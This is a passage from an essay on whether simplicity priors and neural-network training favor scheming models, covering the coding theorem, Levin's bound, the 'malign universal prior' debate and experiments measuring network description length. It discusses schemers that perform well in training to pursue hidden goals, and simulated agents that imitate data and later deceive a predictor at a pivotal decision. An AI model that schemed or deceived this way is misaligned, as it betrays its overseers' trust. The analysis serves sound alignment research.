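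### Many programs for one thing imply a short one

For programs that all produce the same output, the coding theorem limits the shortcut's error. In logarithms, the theorem, which Levin proved and Chaitin found independently, is

−log P(x) = K(x) + O(1).

A string that gets a lot of probability from many long programs must also have a short one, up to an additive constant. That constant depends on the machine, as *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?* (2010) notes.

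1. Run all programs in parallel. For each string, keep a running total of the weights of the programs that have printed it so far.
2. When the total for x first reaches 2^−k, for any whole number k, reserve a new code word of k + 1 bits for x.
3. If 2^−k is the highest level that x ever reaches, its code words have a combined weight of 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + …, which is 2^−k and so at most P(x). Over all strings, the code words weigh at most 1 in total. There is then always room to choose them so that none is the beginning of another.
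4. Write a decoder that repeats this procedure until it reaches a given code word, then prints the string for which that word was reserved. The decoder followed by the shortest code word for x is a program for x.

Suppose that 2^15 programs of 30 bits all print the same string x. Together they contribute 2^−15 to x's total probability, so x gets a code word of 16 bits, and K(x) is at most 16 bits plus the length of the decoder. On an ordinary machine the decoder might take several hundred bits, which would make the new program longer than the original 30-bit ones. The theorem is still true, because the same decoder works for every string, but it doesn't help when a difference of 10 bits matters. An ad hoc code that isn't universal may have no such decoder at all.

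The theorem also depends on programs stopping. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports that Péter Gács refuted a conjecture of Levin's by showing that no constant bound holds for machines that can keep adding to their output forever, though a slightly weaker bound does.

### When a probable class has a simple member

Schemers with different goals are different programs with different behavior, so the coding theorem doesn't apply to them as a class. *Game arguments in computability theory and algorithmic information theory* (2012) explains that complexity and probability correspond closely for single objects but can differ greatly for sets. Levin (2014), in *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements*, presents this as a threat to Occam's razor. The simplest explanation of some data has the highest probability of any single explanation, but that probability may be negligible compared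 with the combined probability of all the complicated ones.

A set can be far more probable than its simplest member, at least in mathematics. Let D be the set of all 1,000-bit strings that have no program shorter than 1,000 bits. Nearly every 1,000-bit string belongs to D. A program that prints the next 1,000 coin tosses might take 100 bits, so D has a probability of about 2^−100 or more. An estimate based only on D's simplest member would be 2^−1,000.

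Levin proves that such sets have to contain a lot of information about the halting problem, the problem of determining which programs eventually stop. Let H be the infinite sequence of bits that records, for every program, whether it stops. The information in D about H is I(D:H) = K(D) − K(D|H), the number of bits that access to H would save in describing D. For every finite set D,

the smallest K(x) for any x in D ≤ −log P(D) + I(D:H), up to logarithmic terms.

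In the example, listing D requires knowing which strings have no short program, and no algorithm can determine that in general. Access to H makes the task easy, so D contains nearly 1,000 bits of information about H, enough to account for the gap. Levin calls such sets "exotic" and claims that no natural or artificial process can generate one. His claim is a version of the Church–Turing thesis, the view that physical processes can't compute anything ordinary computers can't, so it isn't a theorem.

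A small set of random strings isn't exotic. Three records of 1,000 coin tosses each are all complex, but their combined probability is only about three times that of one record, so the simplest one represents the set well. According to *The EL Theorem* (2019), a set whose members are all complex must be exotic if one of them contains little information about the set.

For sets that aren't exotic, the proof uses random sampling. Suppose D has a probability of 2^−15 and we draw 327,680 strings (ten times 2^15) at random from the universal prior. The chance that none of them belongs to D is about e^−10, or one in 22,000. Let Q be a simple probability distribution over sets that are all at least as probable as D. On average, a random list contains a member of nearly all these sets, so some particular list must do so too. If D is a typical set for Q, that list contains a member of D, which we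 can describe by its position in the list. The position takes 19 bits, close to the 15 we wanted, and we also need enough bits to describe Q and construct the list.

*Derandomization under Different Resource Constraints* (2022) gives the exact cost. A set is (α, β)-stochastic if some distribution Q has a complexity of at most α bits and D looks typical under Q to within β bits. If s is −log P(D), rounded up, then D has a member x with

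K(x) < s + α + 2 log β + K(s) + 2 log K(s) + c,

where c is a constant. The proof is harder than the sampling argument suggests because nobody can compute P. As the estimate of P improves, new sets qualify as probable, and the list may need additional members to cover them.

*On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (Epstein, 2022) bounds the length of the shortest yes-or-no rule that agrees with a set of labeled examples. On average, this rule is at most as long as the true rule plus the conditional entropy of the labels given the examples, up to smaller terms. If the true rule takes 300 bits and the labels are always correct, the entropy is zero and the bound is about 300 bits. If each of 1,000 labels has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the bound rises by 469 bits, because a rule that fits every label has to reproduce the mistakes. The result doesn't show that the shortest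 rule agrees with the true one on new examples.

To use Levin's bound for schemers, we would need to know that their goals don't form an exotic set. Suppose a 500-bit program could list every goal of at most 1,000 bits that leads to scheming. The list would have a complexity of at most 500 bits, so it could contain at most 500 bits of information about H. The simplest of these goals would take at most about 500 bits more than −log P(D), plus the smaller terms. Nobody has such a program, or even an exact definition of scheming. But real models run for a limited time, so telling schemers from other models doesn't obviously require solving the halting problem, and it seems reasonable to assume that the set isn't exotic.

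Under the universal prior, the shortcut is then safe when the simplest members of two classes differ by 10,000 bits, because an error of several hundred bits can't reverse a gap that large. It isn't safe for the 40-bit gap between the two pointers, but the limit on their total weight already settled that comparison. Levin's bound doesn't apply to the ad hoc code with 2^15 schemers.

The bound also ignores how long programs run. Levin notes that results of this kind usually still hold when programs have limited memory but often fail when they have limited time, because one-way functions are hard to invert. The theorem guarantees a simple member, but computing that member from its short description may take too long, just as a large number determines its factors but finding them can be slow. A class could therefore get most of its weight from many long, fast programs even if none of its short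 programs is fast enough for a model that has to answer in seconds.

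## Do simple laws of physics make everything inside a universe simple?

A set can have a much shorter description than nearly all of its members. A program of about 120 bits can print every string of a million bits, one after another, but almost every string on the list takes about a million bits to describe. To single one out, we have to add its position on the list, and for most strings the position is as long as the string itself. In general, if x belongs to a finite set S, then

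K(x) ≤ K(S) + log |S|, up to small terms,

where |S| is the number of members. The logarithm is the length of a pointer that can reach any of them. A few members have much shorter pointers. The string of a million zeros, for example, is the first on the list.

The same holds for a universe. Its laws and starting conditions may take few bits, and a program that runs them generates everything that ever happens there. To describe one thing in it, the program must also find that thing:

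K(thing) ≤ laws + starting conditions + place and time + reading rule + a constant.

Each term is the number of bits needed given the terms before it. The reading rule turns whatever is at that place into a string of 0s and 1s.

The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic meters and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so about 326 bits can specify any cubic meter at any second. At the Planck scale, the smallest that physicists usually consider meaningful, an address takes about 820 bits. Both addresses are short as descriptions, but even 326 bits correspond to odds of about 10^98 to 1.

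Suppose the universe is deterministic, and its laws and starting conditions can be described in 1,000 bits. Everything in the observable part then has a description of at most about 1,820 bits plus the reading rule. This includes a record of a million coin tosses, because the program can recompute how each coin fell. If the tosses are truly random, the description must also specify their results, which takes a million bits.

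People who infer that something is simple because physics is simple usually leave out the pointer, the bits needed to pick that thing out of the universe. For example, Yudkowsky's small machine that finds human values by re-running evolution has to recognize a humanlike species when one appears, and the bits needed to do that count toward the machine's description length.

### Agents inside the universal prior

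The length of pointers is central to Paul Christiano's 2016 argument that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside simple simulated universes could steer its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's 2020 version of the argument, considers several programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person's surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The third may be shorter than the second, because the beginning of the universe may be simpler than the state of the Earth, although picking out the typing from the simulation is probably complicated. A fourth program runs a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. This program could be the shortest, and the universal prior ignores how long it takes to run.

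The argument has six steps.

1. Someone conditions the universal prior on a long stream of data, such as the output of a camera, and uses its predictions to make an important decision.
2. The intended explanation of the data runs our universe and reads off the camera. Many of its bits go toward finding that camera and specifying how it records.
3. Other programs run simple universes for so long that intelligent agents evolve and gain control of most of what is there. The program doesn't have to describe the agents, because evolution produces them.
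4. Some of these agents discover that their own laws are simple. They infer that whatever they write at an easily described place will have some weight in the universal prior.
5. They work out what the camera sees and write it there. A program that reads from that place then predicts the camera correctly and keeps its weight.
6. When the important decision comes, they write something else, chosen to further their own goals.

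One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that never switches. Xu replies that the agents inside the universe plan the switch because of what they want, so it isn't written into the program. Similarly, a schemer can work out at runtime that it should do well in training.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using the Game of Life. Programmers who compete to write short code have written its rules in 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 box and 2 bytes for a reading rule such as "report this cell every so many steps". With the 6-byte version of the rules, the total is about 16 bytes, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000. This seems small beside the data, which Xu thinks would contain at least a megabyte of information about the decision and its circumstances.

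But the intended explanation has to account for the same megabyte, so the data's size doesn't favor either program. Only the difference between the two programs' lengths matters. Xu's range is 7,920 bits wide, which corresponds to a factor with 2,385 digits. The choice between the two programming languages alone changes the length by 720 bits. No one knows whether a pattern in an 8-by-8 box can lead to intelligent life, either.

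The agents may also save bits by choosing their targets. They gain nothing by predicting data for someone whose version of the universal prior gives the agents' universe little weight, so they can concentrate on people who use a favorable reference machine. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a machine, which saves 20 to 30 bits. Concentrating on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand of them, saves another 10 bits.

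### Wei Dai's ledger

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth quotes Wei Dai's comparison of the real and the simulated observer. Wei Dai assumes that both universes are deterministic and have the same laws. The simulators build physical copies of the predictor's surroundings, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events.

| Part of the description | Real observer | Simulated observer |
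|---|---|---|
| Laws | The shared laws | The shared laws |
| Starting conditions, given the laws | Those of the predictor's universe | Those of the simulators' universe |
| Pointer | To the predictor's planet | To one of the simulations |

The laws cancel, so if the two sets of starting conditions are about equally simple, only the pointers can make a difference. The simulators' technology and plans take no extra bits, because they arise when the program runs the laws forward. Wei Dai concludes that each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real observer. On that view, if the simulators run a trillion simulations, the simulated observers together have nearly all the weight.

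A trillion simulations don't necessarily have a trillion times the weight of one. The weights of all pointers into a universe sum to at most 1, so the simulations together can't outweigh the program for the simulators' universe. If pointers work like coordinates and each simulation takes 300 bits to locate, a trillion simulations have about the same total weight as a single one with a 260-bit pointer. But if "the only simulation in this universe" takes 30 bits, a trillion copies have about the same total weight as that one simulation, because each copy needs about 40 more bits to distinguish it from the others. In a comment, Wyeth also denies that running a trillion simulations must multiply their weight by a trillion.

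Wei Dai also points out that the ledger holds only if civilizations that reach the predictor's stage of development are fairly likely to become simulators later. Otherwise, universes with simulators could have much less total weight than universes with predictors.

### Wyeth's correction

Wyeth had at first rejected the argument because the simulators also have to specify the planet. A program that runs their universe, finds the simulation of ours and then finds the right planet in it seems to do everything the intended program does, plus extra work. By this reasoning, the simulators only add bits.

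He changed his mind after conversations at a conference, particularly with Sam Eisenstat. The simulators want to influence decision makers, so they would simulate only places that contain them. The simulated observer therefore gets most of the pointer to the planet without extra bits. The universal prior doesn't favor such places. Under it, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the intended explanation needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor on a robot or a planet with life.

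Suppose our laws and starting conditions take 400 bits to describe and the simulators' take 300. Suppose also that finding the predictor takes L bits in our universe but only 20 bits in a simulation.

| Explanation | Length |
|---|---|
| Real observer | 400 + L |
| Simulated observer | 300 + 400 + 20 = 720 |

The simulated observer needs 300 bits for the simulators' universe and another 400 to pick out a simulation of our laws. Its description is shorter only if L is more than 320, so the pointer to the predictor must take more bits than the simulators' whole universe. If L were 20 in both cases, as in Wyeth's original objection, the simulators would add 300 bits and save none.

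Wyeth then argues that the pointer can't take many more bits than the simulators' universe. Intelligent life spreads through that universe, so a program for it also provides a short description of intelligence. The intended explanation can include this 300-bit program, along with instructions for searching our universe for something similar to the intelligence in theirs. L is therefore at most about 320 bits plus the length of the search instructions. In this example, the simulated observer's advantage can't exceed the length of those instructions. But they might be long, because they have to specify how to find intelligence in one universe based on what it looks like in another, and even a 20-bit advantage would give odds of a million to one in the simulated observer's favor.

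Wyeth traces the problem to the universal prior's assumption that the predictor is outside the universe and receives data from it, although any real predictor is a physical part of the universe it predicts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state such failures precisely for AIXI and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

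Vanessa Kosoy, in a review under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that the problem isn't tied to the details of the universal prior. It could affect any predictor that prefers simple explanations, treats itself as separate from the world, and can reason well enough about which universes produce simulators. The separation matters because each hypothesis then needs a "bridge rule" connecting the physical world to the predictor's data, and the simulators' rule is shorter to describe. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has no bridge rules. Kosoy says this removes the simulators' enormous advantage but doesn't rule out the hypotheses that involve them.

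### Pointers to late times

Wyeth now thinks the argument isn't obviously flawed but depends on many assumptions. The simulators' universe has to be simple and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rival simulators. Our universe should be simple too, or they would have to run far more simulations to include it. The predictor must also be able to work out roughly what the simulators would do, or the possibility of simulation wouldn't change its predictions.

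Abram Demski noticed that intelligent life takes a long time to evolve, and that a pointer to a late time can also be long. If the simulators' universe has run for 2^200 steps, an arbitrary step takes about 200 bits to specify. Xu observes that some large numbers have short descriptions, so "start reading at step 10^100" takes few more bits than "start reading at step 0". The simulators can prepare for a step like this, whereas the owner of an ordinary camera didn't choose when to use it based on which times are easiest to specify.

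This helps only if the simulators still exist at one of the easily described times and control what the program reads then. We could instead have the program wait until intelligent life appears, but it would need a description of intelligence. If we have to supply that description anyway, we can use it to point directly to the predictor in our own universe, without the simulators.

The simulated observer's description must also specify when the simulators intervene. Wyeth assumes that they choose pivotal moments and that such moments have short descriptions. At most 2^30 moments can have self-delimiting descriptions of 30 bits or less. At one per second, these would run out in 34 years, so they must become rare in the long run. Each time one passes without an intervention, the simulation hypothesis loses the part of its weight that was assigned to an intervention at that moment. A predictor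 therefore eventually learns that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But the moments may be spread over a very long period, and the possibility of an intervention could affect the predictor's decisions for many years. Wei Dai adds that the simulators can abandon a simulation after intervening and start a new one from an untouched copy, so they don't run out of simulations as data accumulate.

### Can the agents find the output?

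*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the agents have to write their data where the program will read it, but nothing in their universe shows where that is. It describes a machine with separate tapes for calculation and output. The agents live on the calculation tapes, and nothing that happens on the output tape affects them. For every machine that writes 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes 0. The example machine has 80 output instructions with three options each, so the agents face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

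Christiano answered that the agents only need to control the output of machines whose total weight exceeds that of the intended explanation, so they don't have to guess right on every machine. A machine that reads from one particular camera also needs a very specific output rule, and that camera's makers did nothing to make the rule simple. The agents, by contrast, could send signals at record energies, arrange matter in clumps the size of stars, or build a quadrillion cameras. If they guess wrong about which signal means 1, the machine outputs the reverse of the camera's data and immediately loses its weight, so it doesn't work against them. Christiano conceded that the camera has the advantage of appearing earlier in history, when there are fewer other interesting things to read from.

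The critic eventually estimated the number of bits for each step, comparing the agents with a program that directly selects data important to decision makers. Such a program saves the same number of bits by concentrating on important decisions, but it contains no agents who might deceive anyone.

| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The machine hasn't written any output yet | 18 bits | 10–30 |
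| The agents guess well where it reads from | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate the important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive the predictor later | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 bits | 47–277 |
| Program that selects important data directly | 30 bits | 18–100 |

The gap of 66 bits gives odds of about 7 × 10^19 to 1 against the agents. But Christiano thought a single search could replace the first three steps. A program could scan many universes for a pattern that agents would create to be noticed, which he considered easier to specify than "data important to decision makers". The critic agreed this would save many bits, reduced the 40 bits to 25, and guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano also pointed out that the last two steps for the agents, which total 20 bits, imply that only about one civilization in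 a million tries to deceive a predictor. He found this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible".

Both of them estimated the lengths of phrases like "important decision" instead of writing a program for any of these steps. A program would have to spell out what those phrases mean.

### Can the agents compute the prior they want to influence?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different problem in 2024. No program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a computable universe can't use it or simulate anyone who does. At most, they can look for universes where someone uses a computable approximation. But the argument is about the universal prior itself, and it doesn't show that influencing that prior also influences the approximation.

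Simulation makes the problem worse. Suppose the agents simulate a universe in which someone runs the approximation. The approximation can be affected by these agents only if it runs the program that contains them, so the agents end up simulating themselves, along with all the irrelevant galaxies in both universes. The inner copy therefore runs far more slowly than they do. By the time it reaches the point where the approximation reads their output, the agents will have long passed that point in their own history and can no longer change what they wrote.

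Practical approximations of the universal prior also have to favor fast programs, as a speed prior does, and a program that simulates a universe for billions of years is very slow. nostalgebraist concludes that agents can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and can't influence the faster methods that they can reason about.

One reply was that agents can predict a process without simulating it. An expert who advises a government along with nine others can guess which signals the government trusts without simulating the government and the other experts. A chess program can choose good moves with a very crude model of how its opponent thinks several moves ahead. This weakens the objection about slow simulations, because the agents could reason ahead to the decision. Christiano had already said in his exchange with the critic that nobody would be running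 all the programs, and that the predictor and the agents would only reason about each other.

nostalgebraist answered that a small error in an approximation can change the result completely. Air flowing over a wing forms a thin layer where friction matters, and ignoring that layer gives the wrong forces on the wing, however thin it is. Approximations of the universal prior that contain agents with approximations of their own might behave in the same way. Nobody in the discussion had a mathematical model that could settle this.

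Another participant pointed out that agents can still approximate the universal prior from below or draw samples from it. But, as with K, agents can never tell how close the approximation is. The participant also agreed that samples aren't enough to estimate the conditional probabilities needed for prediction.

Another proposal gives every program access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that can use the same oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. This makes self-reference consistent, but the agents may not be able to send a useful message. If they always do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, its answers have to be random. If they do whatever it predicts, many answers are consistent and the agents can't choose among them. A defender replied that the message could still contain a lot of information, because if only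 2 of 2^100 possible actions are consistent, the oracle has narrowed them down by 99 bits. That shows that the predictor can learn something about the agents, but not that the agents can choose what it learns.

I think nostalgebraist's objection succeeds against the usual wording of the argument, in which agents simulate other universes and find people using the universal prior. The replies allow for a weaker version in which the agents and those people reason approximately about each other, but they don't show how much influence the agents would have.

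### What more data can rule out

With enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* infers that agents can't keep influence in the long run, because they lose weight each time they distort a prediction. But this guarantee doesn't cover worlds that contain the predictor, which aren't computable, or worlds that react to its predictions. The reviewer therefore expects the problem to disappear once researchers know how to handle predictors that are part of the world they predict.

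A commenter replied that the agents could wait for a decision on which the predictor never gets feedback. The guarantee also limits the total error but not when errors occur. If the intended program takes 1,000 bits, the predictor's total loss can exceed that program's by up to about 1,000 bits. Giving the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of loss, so the predictor could make about a hundred such errors within the limit, and one may be enough if the decision is irreversible.

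The same issue arises without description lengths. David Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), calls the universal prior "not particularly load-bearing". Matolcsi imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle that has to predict whether the president will later approve of going to war with aliens. By ordinary reasoning, the answer is yes. But the oracle suspects that it is in a simulation whose creators may be trying to influence its answer, so it predicts what they would make happen. Instead of comparing program lengths, the oracle judges how many copies of itself are in simulations and why someone made those simulations. LessWrong's collection *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, the newest by Wyeth from April 2025.

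### The missing estimates

Nobody knows how long the shortest program for our universe is, because physicists don't have a complete set of laws or a full description of the starting conditions. The shortest program for a universe in which intelligent life evolves is also unknown, and Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is a guess. A camera's coordinates take a few hundred bits, but nobody has estimated the length of the reading rule that turns its physical state into data, or of a shorter pointer such as "the first predictor built by intelligent life". Nobody has calculated how many bits it takes to find a simulation, or a message that agents have deliberately made easy to find, either.

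Christiano is also unsure whether advanced civilizations would want to influence predictors, and this is his main uncertainty. They wouldn't have to be devoted to it, because a civilization that tries with a probability of 1% loses only about 7 bits. Wyeth suspects that caring about such influence is a philosophical mistake, and guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

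A later reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked how many universes full of agents have programs shorter than some length m, and how many people who use the universal prior to make decisions live in universes with programs shorter than some length n. Neither count exists, and both would depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine could outweigh the 66-bit gap in the critic's table.

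## Do trained neural networks favor short descriptions?

The last step of a description-length argument assumes that adjusting a network's weights in training favors the same behaviors as the universal prior, which assigns probabilities to programs. Experiments can test this assumption, but not claims about K itself.

### A circuit of fixed size

In the exchange over counting arguments, Belrose objected that deep learning searches over the parameters of an arithmetic circuit with fixed structure, size and runtime, not over Turing machines or circuits of varying length. Every candidate in a training run has the same number of parameters and takes the same time per token, so a penalty on program length, runtime or circuit size is the same for all of them. Belrose concluded that universal, speed and circuit priors don't apply, and that people should study how real networks generalize.

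Hubinger replied that it is "trivially easy" to adapt the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. Hubinger thinks K captures some important facts about how networks generalize and is badly wrong about others. In this view, it is useful for catching inconsistent reasoning, much as a proof checker tests the steps of an argument but not its assumptions. Belrose answered that an obviously incorrect formalism is worse than none. Another critic thought the symbols made arguments about deceptive models harder to evaluate and made them seem more credible than they were.

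Belrose also asked for an example of the adaptation. One possibility is to choose a network's weights at random instead of a program's bits. Suppose the weights take 1,000 bits. "Go right" requires particular values for 40 of them and "go to the coin" for 50, and the remaining bits have no effect. Both networks are 1,000 bits long, but 2^960 settings produce "go right" and 2^950 produce "go to the coin", so the odds favor "go right" by 1,024 to 1.

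The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who estimates how likely a behavior is from the length of a Python program. But a fixed circuit still has its own prior, which is the share of parameter settings that produce each behavior. We still need to find out whether this prior resembles the universal prior and whether SGD follows it.

People in this debate also disagree about whether a bias toward short descriptions would be reassuring. In a related discussion, one participant called a simplicity prior good news for alignment, and another replied that essentially all their hope came from networks not having one.

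### Random inputs and simple outputs

The first evidence came mostly from outside machine learning. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied how probable each output of a map is when the input is random, using maps such as the one from an RNA sequence to the structure it folds into.

Suppose the map has a short description. As in the proof of the coding theorem, a short program can then work out how probable each output is and give an output x with probability P(x) a code word of about −log P(x) bits. So

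P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c),

where c doesn't depend on x. A probable output must be simple, but a simple output needn't be probable, because the map may turn hardly any inputs into it. The coding theorem also has a lower bound, but only because a universal machine can run every program, including the shortest one for x.

A commenter on a forum post about these results found the inequality uninteresting because the program just reuses the definition of the map. The post's author replied that the interesting part was how close real maps came to the bound. Half of all 55-letter RNA sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the structures. Models of the body's daily rhythm, market prices and plant growth also favored simple outputs.

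These tests replace K with the Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns a compressor finds in a string. The bound then becomes 2^(−aK̃(x) − b), where K̃ is the estimate and a and b depend on the map. Dingle and colleagues used values of a from 0.13 for the plants to 0.60 for the market model, so ten extra bits lower the bound by a factor of about 2.5 for the plants and 64 for the market model. Someone who estimates complexity with a compressor therefore can't assume that each extra bit halves the bound, which would give a factor of 1,024 for ten bits.

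One map had a strong bias unrelated to simplicity. It multiplied the input by a 32-by-32 table of random 1s and −1s, then replaced each resulting number with 0 or 1, depending on its sign. The table contains so much information that the map itself isn't simple, and the table's entries determine which outputs are common. Tables built from a single row, shifted by one place each time, produced a bias toward simplicity only if that row was very simple.

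The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* is an early attempt to apply the idea to AI behavior. In its example, someone asks a future version of Siri for a story. Siri could copy one from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post predicts that Siri will copy, because the instructions for copying are much shorter, but it acknowledges that the claim tends to break down on close inspection.

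The mathematics is about the function a network computes on all its inputs, not the length of the instructions for one action. A network whose plans are long and elaborate might still have a short description, such as "Carry out whichever plan gives the best story." Another commenter pointed out that an agent for a task can be simple to build even when what it would do is complicated to explain.

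### An experiment on small networks

A network's architecture is also a map, from parameter settings to functions, and this map has a short description. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis therefore applied the bound to networks in 2018 and found that random parameters mostly produce simple functions. But they couldn't vary this bias much, so some other property might have explained why networks generalize.

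Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of their networks' bias toward simple functions by changing the spread of the initial weights. With the type of unit they chose, a wider spread weakens the bias. Their networks had ten layers of 40 units and computed yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Seven bits give 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew 10^8 random parameter settings, wrote each network's 128 answers as a string, and measured the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity.

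They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test. When the target function was simple, networks with a narrow spread of initial weights generalized much better than networks with a wide one. When the target was very complex, both did poorly.

The size of the bias matters as well as its direction, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. With the narrow spread, each function's probability fell roughly as 2^−K, which canceled this growth, so random networks were about equally likely to have any level of complexity. With the widest spread, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most random networks computed one of them.

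Suppose a function's probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K). All the functions of complexity 100 together would then be 256 times as probable as all those of complexity 20. A bias that is slightly too weak can therefore reverse a prediction about a whole class, even though each simple function remains far more probable than each complex one.

To test whether SGD follows this prior, the researchers predicted the complexity of trained networks without training any. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the most accurate functions and multiplied it by the fraction of random networks at that level. The predictions captured the main trends in networks trained from 1,000 random starting points. In this small system, SGD behaved roughly like a random draw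 from the parameter settings that fit the data.

This is the best support for step four, but it falls far short of establishing it. Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern when networks classified images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, but these networks were too large for the full calculation. They measured complexity for the digits with the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between a network's answers are packed. They expect much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 to come from biases that the training procedure adds.

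The match with Kolmogorov complexity (K) is also loose. For strings of only 128 bits, changing the reference machine can alter K by more than the range of complexities in the experiment. The experiment supports only a bias toward functions that are simple as measured by a particular compressor. Its functions take seven bits as input and involve no goals, so we can't tell from the result whether "gold coins" or "what the developers want" is simpler for a network to pursue.

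### Measuring the description length of a network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) attempt part of the calculation that Hubinger would also accept, using actual parameter settings. They move a trained network's parameters in random directions until its outputs change by more than a small amount. From these distances, they estimate the probability that randomly initialized parameters would fall within the region where the outputs stay nearly the same. The negative logarithm of that probability is the network's description length when the initial distribution is used as the description language.

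For Pythia 31M, a small open language model, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Yet storing the model's 31 million parameters at 32 bits each would take only about a billion bits. The initial distribution can be an inefficient code for trained weights, and the method is also more likely to underestimate a region's size than to overestimate it. Without a correction, its estimates are typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. One million orders of magnitude is 3.3 million bits, so such measurements can't detect the 40-bit gap between a schemer's pointer and an aligned model's, or even a gap of 10,000 bits.

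Scherlis and Belrose find that networks that overfit occupy smaller regions of parameter space than networks that generalize. This agrees with the "volume hypothesis" that training reaches good solutions mainly because they take up more of that space. In the strictest version of the hypothesis, training draws parameters in exact proportion to their prior probability and fit to the data. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks, and prefer one that applies only to whole regions of good solutions. They also find that description length increases as a language model trains, so a bias toward simplicity doesn't mean training makes a network simpler.

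Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models with redundant parameters, provides a related measure called the local learning coefficient, λ. The region around a trained network where the loss (the error that training reduces) rises by no more than ε has a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Specifying the network to that tolerance therefore takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. In a two-parameter model where the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is 1 and a tolerance of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. If one parameter has no effect and the loss is still quadratic in the other, λ is 1/2 and the same tolerance takes 5 bits.

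Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a two-part code, which describes a model and then uses it to describe n data points, exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n. They also compared λ with ordinary compression in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters by rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed for each weight rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). This shows that the two measures of complexity agree, but not that SGD selected the networks with the lowest λ.

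These measures all depend on the architecture. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) constructs one more closely connected to K. The paper shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine that reads its program from the start of the input. It then defines description lengths for transformers. As the transformer grows, these are at least as good as the best two-part code based on K, up to a constant. One version is smooth enough to minimize directly with ordinary training.

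They tested it on parity (whether a sequence has an odd number of 1s) and checked whether the networks also succeeded on sequences unlike those in training.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Description length of the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new kinds of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit the data | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Fit the data and keep the description short | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
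| Set by hand | Fit the data and keep the description short | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The network could represent the short solution, and the objective strongly favored it, but training from random weights still ended with a description about 3,200 times as long. In a simpler test with a two-layer network, training again failed to match a solution set by hand. This failure is a more serious problem for step four than ciphers that no one can learn, because here the training objective rewarded short descriptions.

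*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) writes a network as a sequence of symbols, with a shorthand for repeated parts, and proves that a network that encodes a short program has a short description. But its upper limit on the length of that description grows with the cube of the program's length, so if two programs differ in length by 10 bits, the descriptions of the networks that encode them needn't differ by the same amount.

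The measures relate to K in different ways:

| Measure | What it measures | Does it track K? |
|---|---|---|
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | Patterns in a list of the function's outputs | Partly. It rates the output of a short pseudorandom program as complex. |
| Critical sample ratio | Density of the boundaries between answers | Weakly. Parity has a short program, but its answer changes whenever one bit does. |
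| Local volume | Share of starting points that behave like the trained network | In one direction. A large share implies a short description given the architecture, but a small share doesn't imply a long one. |
| Local learning coefficient | How fast the region of low loss shrinks | Only relative to the architecture. |
| Coarsest usable rounding | Precision the weights need | It gives an upper limit, since the rounded weights are a description. |
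| Shaw and colleagues' objective | Bits needed to send the weights | Its minimum does in the limit of large networks, but training may not reach the minimum. |

### The agent that ran past the coin

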